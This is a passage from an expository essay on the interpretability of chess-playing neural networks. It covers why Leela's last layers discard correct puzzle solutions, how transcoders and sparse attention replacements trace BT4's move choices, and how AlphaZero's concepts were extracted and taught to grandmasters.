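| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Layer 14 | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

After layer 0 the network gives every capture by the queen a high probability, including three that lose the queen for nothing, so it probably ranks the mating capture first for a bad reason. At layer 12 the mating capture is far more probable than the losing ones, as one would expect if information about the mate had arrived. Within two more layers, most of the probability moves to queen retreats. The most likely retreat, to c8, leaves Black nearly five pawns behind according to Stockfish.

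The value output also misses the mate. In the puzzle position it gives Black a 96.0% chance of losing, but in the position after the capture on f1 it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on forgotten puzzles and found the look-ahead working much as it does in solved ones. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where they could test it. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. In the mate in two, zeroing the one weight between the third and first moves' squares cut the final probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore supplied most of the small probability that the capture kept in the final output.

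It is less certain how many of the middle-layer solutions came from look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was still on top after layer 13. Zeroing the same weight removed the right move from the top in 29.9% of them, against 9.8% for zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. Zeroing a similar weight in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, since the information can take other routes. But in some of the remaining puzzles, a bias towards checks and captures may have put the right move on top, as it seems to have done after layer 0 in the example.

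A researcher who found the look-ahead to the mate in two in this position could show that it can be decoded, that the layers compute it and that it affects the policy. These are the usual grounds for saying that a network uses something. Yet if the researcher predicted from them that Leela would capture on f1, the prediction would be wrong. To predict the move, the researcher would also need to know what else the network computes and how much weight the last layers give it. Judging Leela by its move would be equally misleading, because a player who retreats the queen has normally missed the mate.

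### Why the last layers prefer safety

In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela's output replaces that first move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela has a general preference for safe play. They used a measure based on Stockfish 8's evaluation terms. By this measure, the early and middle layers favoured making threats and exposing the opponent's king, and the late layers shifted towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

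The shift could coincide with the forgetting without causing it, so they tested its effect by intervening in the network. They had already raised Leela's success on general puzzles by adjusting the activations after layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose it.

A less interesting explanation may be that nearly all of these solutions are forcing moves, so any push that makes captures and checks more likely would help, whether or not it had anything to do with safety. The same push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, which suggests that it does more than uncover solutions the network already had. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how closely each of 31 Stockfish terms is associated with captures, checks, sacrifices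 and quiet moves. More closely associated terms tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four terms for threats and king safety worked clearly better than this association predicts, especially the term for the opponent's threats. The preference for safety is therefore probably part of the cause, along with a general dislike of forcing moves.

In a further experiment, pushing the activations after layer 2, this time towards attacking the opponent's king, worked almost as well. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these, the right move's probability hardly differed from normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the last layer. The early push had mainly reduced how much the last layer lowers that probability.

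Nobody yet knows how the network implements this preference. Sandmann and colleagues list that as a limitation, along with having run the causal experiments on only one network. They also relied on Stockfish's terms, which score the position after a single move and may not match what Leela represents.

### What training would have asked for

Leela's policy is trained to match the search's visit counts, not to solve puzzles, so it could have learned to favour the quiet moves if the search did too. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. On average, the right move received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Measured by the loss used to train the policy, the policy after layer 13 was closer to these visit counts than the final output was in 77.5%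 of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the visit counts would have pushed the network towards the solution.

The objective thus sets the right target in these positions, but they very probably never came up in training, which minimises the average loss over the positions that do. The network uses the same weights for every position. In ordinary games, giving up the queen is nearly always a blunder, so a strong preference against it lowers the average loss even if it is wrong in a few positions.

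### The case for the last layers

The last layer adds about 600 Elo points, although the name "forgotten puzzles" makes it sound like a defect. It also helps in many puzzles. Among 23,601 difficult ones that Leela solves, the policy after layer 13 ranks the right move first in only 76.7%. The last layer lowers the average policy loss from 1.03 to 0.52 in these solved puzzles, and raises it from 1.72 to 2.22 in the forgotten ones. The two changes are almost equal in size, but Sandmann and colleagues sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right, so the last layer was bound to look good in one group and bad in the other. The tournament ratings, which don't have this problem, clearly favour keeping the layer.

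Building the push towards riskier play into Leela permanently would also be unsafe. The push made Leela fail some puzzles it had previously solved, even though sacrifices work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games.

The complete program can also correct most of the damage by searching. The value output recognises the win once the right move is on the board, so the move's average value rises as soon as the search tries it. Here is how often Leela's search found the right first move in the forgotten puzzles, using either the normal policy or the one read after layer 13:

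| Search limit, in positions | Normal policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With the normal policy, Leela needs a longer search to find these moves because their priors are low. In the solved puzzles, the policy after layer 13 catches up with very little search, reaching 98.6% with eight positions and 99.6% with 32.

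## Tracing one decision through the network

Patching can show that the activations on a square matter to a move, but those activations mix everything the network has computed about the square. To recover a reason, a researcher has to split them into parts that each mean one thing, then follow the parts that affect a particular move. Lin and colleagues did this for a Leela network called BT4 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026). Their work is the strongest challenge so far to premise 4, that nobody can read the activations well enough to recover the network's reasons.

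### Why single neurons are hard to read

Besides its attention heads, each layer of Leela's transformer has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each square separately. For each square, the MLP computes intermediate numbers, called neurons, and combines them into a result that the layer adds to the square's activations.

One way to interpret a neuron is to collect the positions that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Often they share no single feature, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is that a network must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. This is called superposition.

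In an invented example, a network represents three concepts with two numbers: (1, 0) for an exposed king, (−0.5, 0.87) for a trapped rook and (−0.5, −0.87) for an undefended queen. To detect the trapped rook, a later layer multiplies the first number by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, and adds the results. This gives 1 for the trapped rook and −0.5 for either of the others, and the layer can set negative results to zero. Detection is less accurate when two concepts occur together. An exposed king and a trapped rook add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each then registers at only half strength. If they rarely occur together, fitting more concepts into fewer numbers helps the network more than the occasional error hurts it. But someone who looks only at the first number sees −0.5 for both the trapped rook and the undefended queen, and can't tell them apart.

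Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, deliberately made concepts share neurons. They first trained a small language model with a very wide MLP in which only a few neurons could be active at once. Its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model. When they then trained a normal, denser MLP to imitate the wide one, concepts that previously had their own neurons ended up sharing them.

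Attention heads have the same problem. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that about a quarter of the simple operations extracted from a language model's attention layers were spread over several heads. A single head can also do several unrelated jobs.

### From sparse autoencoders to replacement layers

The first tool for separating shared concepts was the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a list of activations x as

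x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction in the activations, each f is the strength of that direction in the current position, and b is a constant. There are many more directions than activations, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given position. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts, so people have to work out afterwards what its features mean.

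In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested autoencoders on language models trained on chess and Othello, where the true state of the board is known. According to the accompanying post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, autoencoders captured far more about the board from trained models than from random ones. The trained models learned from records of games rather than from self-play with search.

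*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied the method to an older, convolutional Leela network. Poupart paired positions from the best line of play with positions from worse lines, and trained the autoencoder to separate the features each pair shared from those that differed. One feature seemed to mark protected pieces and safe squares, and another seemed to mark threats by rooks, but Poupart chose these examples by hand. A probe that used all the features to identify positions from the better line had a precision of only 58%, so the features evidently captured little of what made one plan better than another.

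An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how a layer produced them. A transcoder addresses this by learning to imitate an MLP. It takes the same input x and predicts the MLP's output y:

f = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂f + b₂

The first line computes a strength for every feature. TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, strengths of 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 1.4 become 0, 3.1, 0 and 1.4. The second line multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the prediction ŷ as close as possible to y. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tested both methods on their sparse model, whose true units they knew. The transcoder's features resembled those units considerably more than the autoencoder's did.

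For attention, He and colleagues devised a replacement they call Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It has thousands of small heads, each of which can add only one fixed direction to a square's activations. The strength of a head on square i is

zᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢ₆₄v₆₄

Here v₁ to v₆₄ are the numbers the head reads from the 64 squares of a chessboard, and each A is the weight it gives one of them. Again, only the K strongest heads on each square contribute. The terms in the sum show where the information came from, for example that a feature on h7 is active mainly because of a bishop on d3.

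### From features to a pathway

BT4 has 15 layers, each with 1,024 activations per square and 32 attention heads. Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder and a Lorsa for every layer, making 30 replacement layers. Each replacement layer has 16,384 features, for a total of 491,520, and K = 30, which means 30 features are active on each of the 64 squares. A single position therefore has 57,600 feature activations across the 30 replacement layers.

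To find the ones that matter for a move, Lin and colleagues changed the original network's activations by

α · f · d

where f is the feature's strength and d its direction. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution, and −2 reverses it. They measured how each removal changed the move's probability and, in the main example, kept the 200 most influential features. They then removed these features one at a time to see which later ones they affected. The result is a diagram of features and their effects on each other, which they call a reasoning pathway. In tests on 100 positions, the probability of the top move changed almost in proportion to α, so the ranking of features should not depend much on the size of the push.

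### A mate in one that the network underrates

In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from reaching h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to taking the knight with a pawn, which also gives check, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. The mistake is unusual, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

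In the first part of the pathway, Lorsa features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues blocked this connection in all three layers, the probability of the mate fell only from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they reversed the features with α = −2, it fell to 0.7%. The features' directions are very similar, so they probably represent the same thing in different layers, and other features may partly make up for their loss. Reversing the features does more than delete the information about the bishop, so the drop to 0.7% overstates how much the network normally relies on them.

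The second part is more convincing. A feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It is active on g7, where the black knight stands, but not on h7, which the rook can't reach. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, so that later layers received the signal for a defended pawn. The probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. A later feature for a knight blocking a rook's protection disappeared from h7, and one for checkmate by the queen weakened by 31.5%. A chess player would expect these changes if the rook defended the pawn, so one could have predicted the effect on the move and some of the steps in between from the feature's name.

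The third part concerns the mistake itself. White has a pawn on g2 that plays no part in the checkmate. Removing it from the board makes BT4 choose the mate with near certainty. Lin and colleagues found a feature in the first layer that detects White's own pawns, and removing its activation on g2 had almost the same effect:

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn feature on g2 removed |
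|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The network thus already had what it needed to favour the mate, but information about an irrelevant pawn suppressed the move. As in the forgotten puzzles, something else the network computed outweighed the good move.

The reason the pawn has this effect is less clear. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network represent the queen on h3 as protected, and so give less weight to moving it. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%, and this later feature is moderately correlated with whether the queen is protected. But when they reversed the queen-exchange feature directly, a much bigger change, the mate gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 from removing the pawn feature.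 The explanation also implies that removing the pawn feature should make other queen moves more attractive, but removing it almost eliminated the queen capture on d7.

Their other proposed link involves a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen. Removing the pawn feature moved this one from g2 to g7, as if a danger had appeared there. Copying it to g7 in the original position lowered the probability of the pawn capture only from 35.8% to 32.6%. Both links may be real, but together they account for a small part of the change, so most of the route from the pawn to the mistake remains unexplained.

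Lin and colleagues call the mistake "defensive fixation", an excessive concern with safety. This only loosely fits the preference for safe moves that Sandmann and colleagues found in the late layers of another Leela network, since BT4's top move here is a capture with check rather than a quiet retreat. Lin and colleagues have firmly established only that one nameable feature, on one square, determines whether BT4 finds the mate.

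### Other moves and other positions

Readable features are not rare. In ratings of how consistent each unit's activity looked, the two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while ordinary neurons averaged 2.05. These ratings measure how plausible an interpretation looks, not whether it accurately describes what the network computes.

Lin and colleagues therefore also wrote rules for some of the features and compared them with the squares where the features were active. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit its rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active. The pawn detector had a precision of 100%. Some tactical features reached only about 70%, so their names were wrong on about three in ten of the squares where they were active. Several features had low recall, perhaps because the network divides a concept like "attack on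 the queen" into narrower ones.

They also compared the pathways of the two most probable moves in each position, using the 100 most influential features for each move. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the features in either list. This overlap was 14% when both moves started from the same square and below 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. Features on the same pathway also affected each other far more than features on different pathways did.

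Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning, in which the network works on several moves at once, mostly separately. Some separation is likely anyway, because the policy output scores each move from only two squares. A list of the features behind a knight move may explain why its score is high, but not why it is higher than a bishop move's score. Explaining the comparison also requires a list for the bishop move, with mostly different features, and a way to weigh the two lists against each other.

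The pathways can also help explain less forcing moves, where search trees give little help. In one middlegame, BT4 correctly gives its highest probability, 42.7%, to a knight sacrifice on e5. The pathway includes opening a column for the rook on d1, preparing a queen check on f7 and developing a bishop to g2. These are recognisable reasons, and the annotator, a player rated above 2,100, would have been inclined to play the bishop move at once. But the pathway doesn't explicitly represent the role of a knight on c3, which the researchers considered relevant. The names of features are also weaker evidence for such reasons than the interventions in the mating example.

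Other chess networks have readable features too. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human moves, and found features for forks and pins among the transcoder's 8,192. Some features made no sense from the positions that activated them alone, but became clear when the researchers looked at which squares were active. To avoid picking the best examples, they published the first 20 features from each layer. They call their results preliminary.

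In November 2026, Jiao and colleagues tested whether such features affect moves across many positions. They used an autoencoder on Maia-2 to find features associated with particular chess concepts, then strengthened them in positions where the network predicted a blunder for weak players. For the weakest players, the rate of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with a rise to only 16.3% when random features were strengthened. Across the skill levels at which the network had been making mistakes, the share of moves that failed to deal with the relevant concept, such as a threatened piece, fell from 93.7% to 48.6%. This is good evidence that features with human meanings can influence a network's moves, at least when the network imitates people.

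### How far this makes the strategy explicit

The features most resemble an explicit strategy in that BT4 uses at least some of them to choose its moves. Lin and colleagues showed this by changing the original network's activations, which altered its moves. But an effect on the output doesn't prove that a feature's name is right. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a direction for pinned pieces in Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer. Pushing the activations along it changed the network's evaluations, but control tests, including one with a direction for a broader concept, cast doubt on whether the change was about pins. The rook experiment in BT4 is stronger evidence than a single push of this kind because several later features also changed as expected from the feature's name. The proposed reasons for the g2 pawn's influence don't have comparable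 support.

The replacement layers also leave out part of the computation. Their typical error was less than 30% of the size of the original output in every layer, but in the worst layers they missed up to 40% of the output's variation, and small errors can build up from one layer to the next. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model, the new model's most likely next word matched the original's for only half of the test prompts. They could correct the errors for one prompt at a time, but this guarantees only that the outputs match, not that the new model computes them in the same way.

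Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 43% and mostly missed the rare ones. In real language models, partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability, and equally well on targeted edits. These tests didn't use Lin and colleagues' replacement layers, but they give reason to doubt that a readable list of features matches the concepts the network uses. A feature for a rare but decisive pattern would be especially easy to miss.

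Even if the features were perfect, someone would still have to interpret them. Lin and colleagues found that language models still struggle to name chess features reliably, even when given the board and the active squares. At one minute each, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to label all 491,520 features, about four years of full-time work. Some features are active so often that they have no obvious meaning. Even with every feature named, a reader wouldn't know how the features combine, and the explanation of the g2 pawn fails at that step.

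This also makes the effect of a change harder to predict. A chess player could guess what would happen if h7 looked defended, but probably no one could have guessed from the name "own pawn" that removing one such feature would triple the probability of a checkmate on the other side of Black's defences. With BT4, unlike the old Stockfish formula, researchers mostly have to make the change and measure what happens.

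Lin and colleagues studied only one chess network, BT4. The features and pathways they found may not carry over to another Leela network, let alone to one trained from a different random start. The same combination of transcoders and Lorsa is now also available for a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models.

The pathways also explain only the policy, not the value that the network gives to positions at the ends of a search tree or how the search turns many such values into a move. In the mating example, the full program would almost certainly play the mate whatever effect the g2 pawn had on the policy, because a prior of 28.8% is high enough for the search to try the queen move early.

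## Strategic ideas that have no human name

A researcher who labels the features of a chess network has only the words that chess players already use. If a feature tracks something players have never singled out, the label will be vague or wrong, even if the researcher has isolated the feature cleanly. Probes can't find such a feature, since each one tests for a known concept. So part of AlphaZero's strategy might stay unexplained even if researchers could trace every activation.

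Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas of this kind and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. They write M for the knowledge in the machine and H for human knowledge. The two overlap on matters such as the danger of an exposed king, but only H includes how to exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time. They focus on M − H, the knowledge found only in the machine. In their view, most attempts to interpret networks have covered only the overlap.

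AlphaZero's strength doesn't prove that M − H contains any concepts, because a program could beat every grandmaster with familiar ideas by calculating further. Much of AlphaZero's superiority comes from its search. Schut and colleagues say it may also come from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people lack. They call both "superhuman knowledge", so the term includes unfamiliar uses of familiar ideas.

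### What could make a concept new

The main historical example is from Go. In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would play it. Dean recounts that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, lost the game, and later called AlphaGo creative.

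Go players already called this kind of move a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo surprised them by playing it on the fifth line from the edge, where they believed it gave the opponent too much territory. The existing terms describe the move well, but they don't help a player recognise the positions in which the usual advice against it is wrong.

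A machine's concept could be new in the modest sense of being a better judgement of when a known idea applies. It could also be an unfamiliar combination of known ideas, or a property of positions that no existing words describe. Only in the last case would someone who could read the network perfectly lack words for what they found. People could then coin a term, as they did when they borrowed "fork" and "outpost" from ordinary language, but the term would be useful only if they could learn to recognise new cases of the property, because otherwise it would just name a list of numbers.

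Schut and colleagues point out that describing any concept in words makes it sound like an existing one. A sceptic can always reply that a supposedly new idea is only a long-term sacrifice, and a more careful description won't settle the argument. The researchers therefore define a concept without reference to words, as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They test a concept by checking whether one player or program can teach it to another, which should then do better on positions it hasn't seen.

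### Comparing the chosen line with worse ones

The researchers began with positions that AlphaZero had learned to handle late in its training. They took two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two policies disagreed about the best move. For each position, they ran a search and extracted its preferred line of play and a worse line from the same search tree, one with a lower value or fewer visits.

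If AlphaZero had a reason to choose the first line, the positions along that line should contain more of something than the positions along the worse one. Schut and colleagues assume that this something corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. The weighted sum v · z then measures how much of it a position with activations z contains, as in a linear probe. To find v, they solve this problem:

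minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t up to T

Here z⁺_t is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻_t is the list after t moves of the worse line, T is the length of the lines and d is the number of activations in the layer. Minimising the sum of the sizes pushes most of the weights in v to zero. (As written, a v made up entirely of zeros would be the best solution, so the actual calculation presumably requires a gap of some minimum size.)

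In an invented example, a layer has only three activations, each line has two moves, and the gap must be at least 1:

| | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |
| After move 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |

The smallest v that works is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 after each move. It gives no weight to the second activation, which is higher in the worse line at first and lower later, or to the third, which doesn't differ until the second move.

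Because a layer has 16,384 activations, a huge number of solutions fit a single pair of lines, most of them by accident. Schut and colleagues rule out many of these by adding worse lines that branch off at later points along the chosen one, each adding more inequalities. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. They also discard pairs of lines with nearly equal values and visit counts, since the search may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

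The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of optimisation on concepts that people had already labelled. Vectors found in one late layer satisfied 99% of new comparisons for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a standard collection of strategic puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's evaluation terms. Strengthening the vector for a strategic theme in AlphaZero's activations could improve its moves in puzzles on that theme, and more accurate vectors helped more. This is causal evidence that the method can find directions the network uses.

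The method gives only indirect evidence about the unlabelled concepts. A direction that separates a good line from several bad ones may only correlate with the reason for the choice. For example, a line might win because it traps a rook, and also happen to leave more pawns on dark squares than the bad lines do. The method also looks for one concept per plan, although a plan may depend on several, and it misses any concept that the network doesn't represent as a single direction.

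### Can it be taught, and is it new?

Most of the vectors this procedure produces are uninteresting, because they either represent concepts that people already know or fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues filtered the vectors in two stages.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, whose chosen and worse lines also satisfied the inequalities for v. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose policy agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student's policy to match the final version's on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

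In the published examples, students learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that self-play would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach. Even on random positions, students taught with prototypes did better than students taught with random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good teaching material in general, and only part of the improvement is specific to the concept.

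This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report the figure together with the 20% rule for choosing the student, so it is unclear how many failed because the student already knew too much and how many because it couldn't learn them.

The other filter compares each remaining vector with human play. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from grandmasters' games. From each set they extracted the basic directions along which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild v as a weighted sum of k directions from one set or the other:

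novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

If 1,000 directions from human games leave an error of 0.40, for example, and 1,000 from AlphaZero's games leave 0.35, the score is +0.05. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors would survive both filters.

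Schut and colleagues also used the same data to argue more generally that M − H is not empty. In the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value branches, activations from AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The raw inputs were about equally varied, with 728 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games. But a direction in the activations does not necessarily correspond to a strategic idea, and the extra 5% could come from unusual positions in AlphaZero's games rather than from a different way of evaluating them.

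The novelty score has a similar weakness. The researchers found the vectors in positions from AlphaZero's own games, which gives the directions from those games an advantage. A high score also means only that a pattern is poorly represented in a sample of grandmaster games. Grandmasters may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or they may have considered and rejected it. The filter is a reasonable way to choose promising candidates, but it can't establish that no person has had the idea.

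### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle that survived the filters, White has to choose a ninth move in an opening. The grandmaster who tried it put the bishop on e3, which follows the usual advice to develop the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5. If Black drives it away by advancing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. White has lost no time, because both sides have spent one extra move, and the only difference is that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7.

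The difference matters several moves later. In one line Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen recaptures there. Black then moves a knight to g4, exposing the queen to attack from a bishop. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn won earlier in the line, a loss of about two pawns by the usual count. White has no immediate checkmate or win of material and continues developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be lost if that pawn were still on h7.

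Chess players have long known about queen sacrifices and about using a bishop to provoke a weakness. The link between the two, where a small change to the pawns makes a slow queen sacrifice possible, seems unfamiliar.

It is less clear that this link is why AlphaZero chose the move. In the preprint's main line, Black exchanges knights on f3 before advancing the pawn, and the queen sacrifice never happens. White ends up slightly better for other reasons. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster also gave a different explanation. With the pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing another pawn to f5 no longer works well, and the h6 pawn gives White a target for a pawn attack. Both explanations are plausible, and both use ordinary chess vocabulary. To find out which one accounts for AlphaZero's choice, someone would have to remove one of these factors and see whether AlphaZero still preferred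 the move.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. White plays a quiet queen move to d2 and, in one line, later pushes the b-pawn next to its own king on b1. Players normally avoid this because it exposes the king, but here it gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Among the known concepts they compared it with, the concept's vector was most strongly linked to space and recapturing material. They summarize the concept as involving small tactical threats that improve White's pieces and restrict Black's. That would fit many good moves, so a player could hardly find the bishop move from the summary alone.

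### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers couldn't put the concepts into words precisely, so they taught them by example. They chose very strong players, following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what lies just beyond their unaided ability. All four were grandmasters who had held world championship titles. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800.

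Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and wrote down their thoughts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last round at random, and never gave the players a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

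| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.) Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The player who studied the concept with the bishop move solved none of its four puzzles at first, then two of the four new ones.

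Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. Nearly half of the 11 additional correct answers came from one player. Puzzles also vary in difficulty, and with only four per concept in each round, chance could easily make the last round easier for some concepts. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32, even if the gains were spread as evenly as possible. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

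The more serious problem is that, after a dozen puzzles with strange answers, the players may simply have learned to consider moves they would normally reject. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas, so they should be less susceptible to it than weaker players. That is plausible, but the study had no control group to check it, such as other grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test. The researchers did make a similar comparison for the student networks, using random positions.

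In the last round, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies. The players may instead have learned what AlphaZero's moves tend to look like, but not how to tell when such a move is good.

One failure suggests that judgement was the difficult part. The concept involved giving up material to gain space. In the first round, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance and described the general plan well. In the last round, the same player rejected another pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook would be badly placed there and White could keep advancing the pawn. The player knew that both material and activity mattered, but weighed them differently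 than AlphaZero did.

The study therefore supports only the fairly limited conclusion that very strong players can probably learn something new from AlphaZero's choices and apply it to new positions. They may have learned 13 separate concepts, or a general taste for space, quiet improving moves and sacrifices without a quick return. Even a general taste would be knowledge gained from the program. To tell the two apart, researchers could teach a player one concept and test them on another. If the player improved just as much on the untaught concept, the concept vectors would have contributed little to the improvement.

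### Learning a strategy without stating it

Even if the players did learn separate concepts, AlphaZero's strategy would still not have become explicit. The players could read the positions and lines of moves they were shown, but they were not told what the examples had in common. The vector v is exact, and a computer can check it against any position, but a person can't read it. The players would have gained an implicit skill, closest to a grandmaster's feel for a position.

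After the puzzle with the bishop, a grandmaster could at least try to write a rule, such as "Before developing a bishop to its natural square, see whether it can first provoke a weakening pawn move." Other players could test this rule on thousands of positions and find the exceptions. If AlphaZero usually followed it, the rule would usefully describe the program's behaviour, though not necessarily how the network arrives at its moves.

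Players were drawing such rules from AlphaZero's games long before this study. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's 2019 book *Game Changer* analysed the games in detail. The preprint recounts that people noticed AlphaZero's tendency to advance the pawns at the edges of the board, which is easy to describe and imitate. Schut and colleagues object that people who study games in this way look at the machine's knowledge through human concepts and so tend to find only what they can already describe. The objection is fair, but this method, unlike theirs, produces advice that one player can pass on to another in a sentence. It is uncertain how far professionals have adopted AlphaZero's ideas, and the preprint cites only preliminary work on the question.

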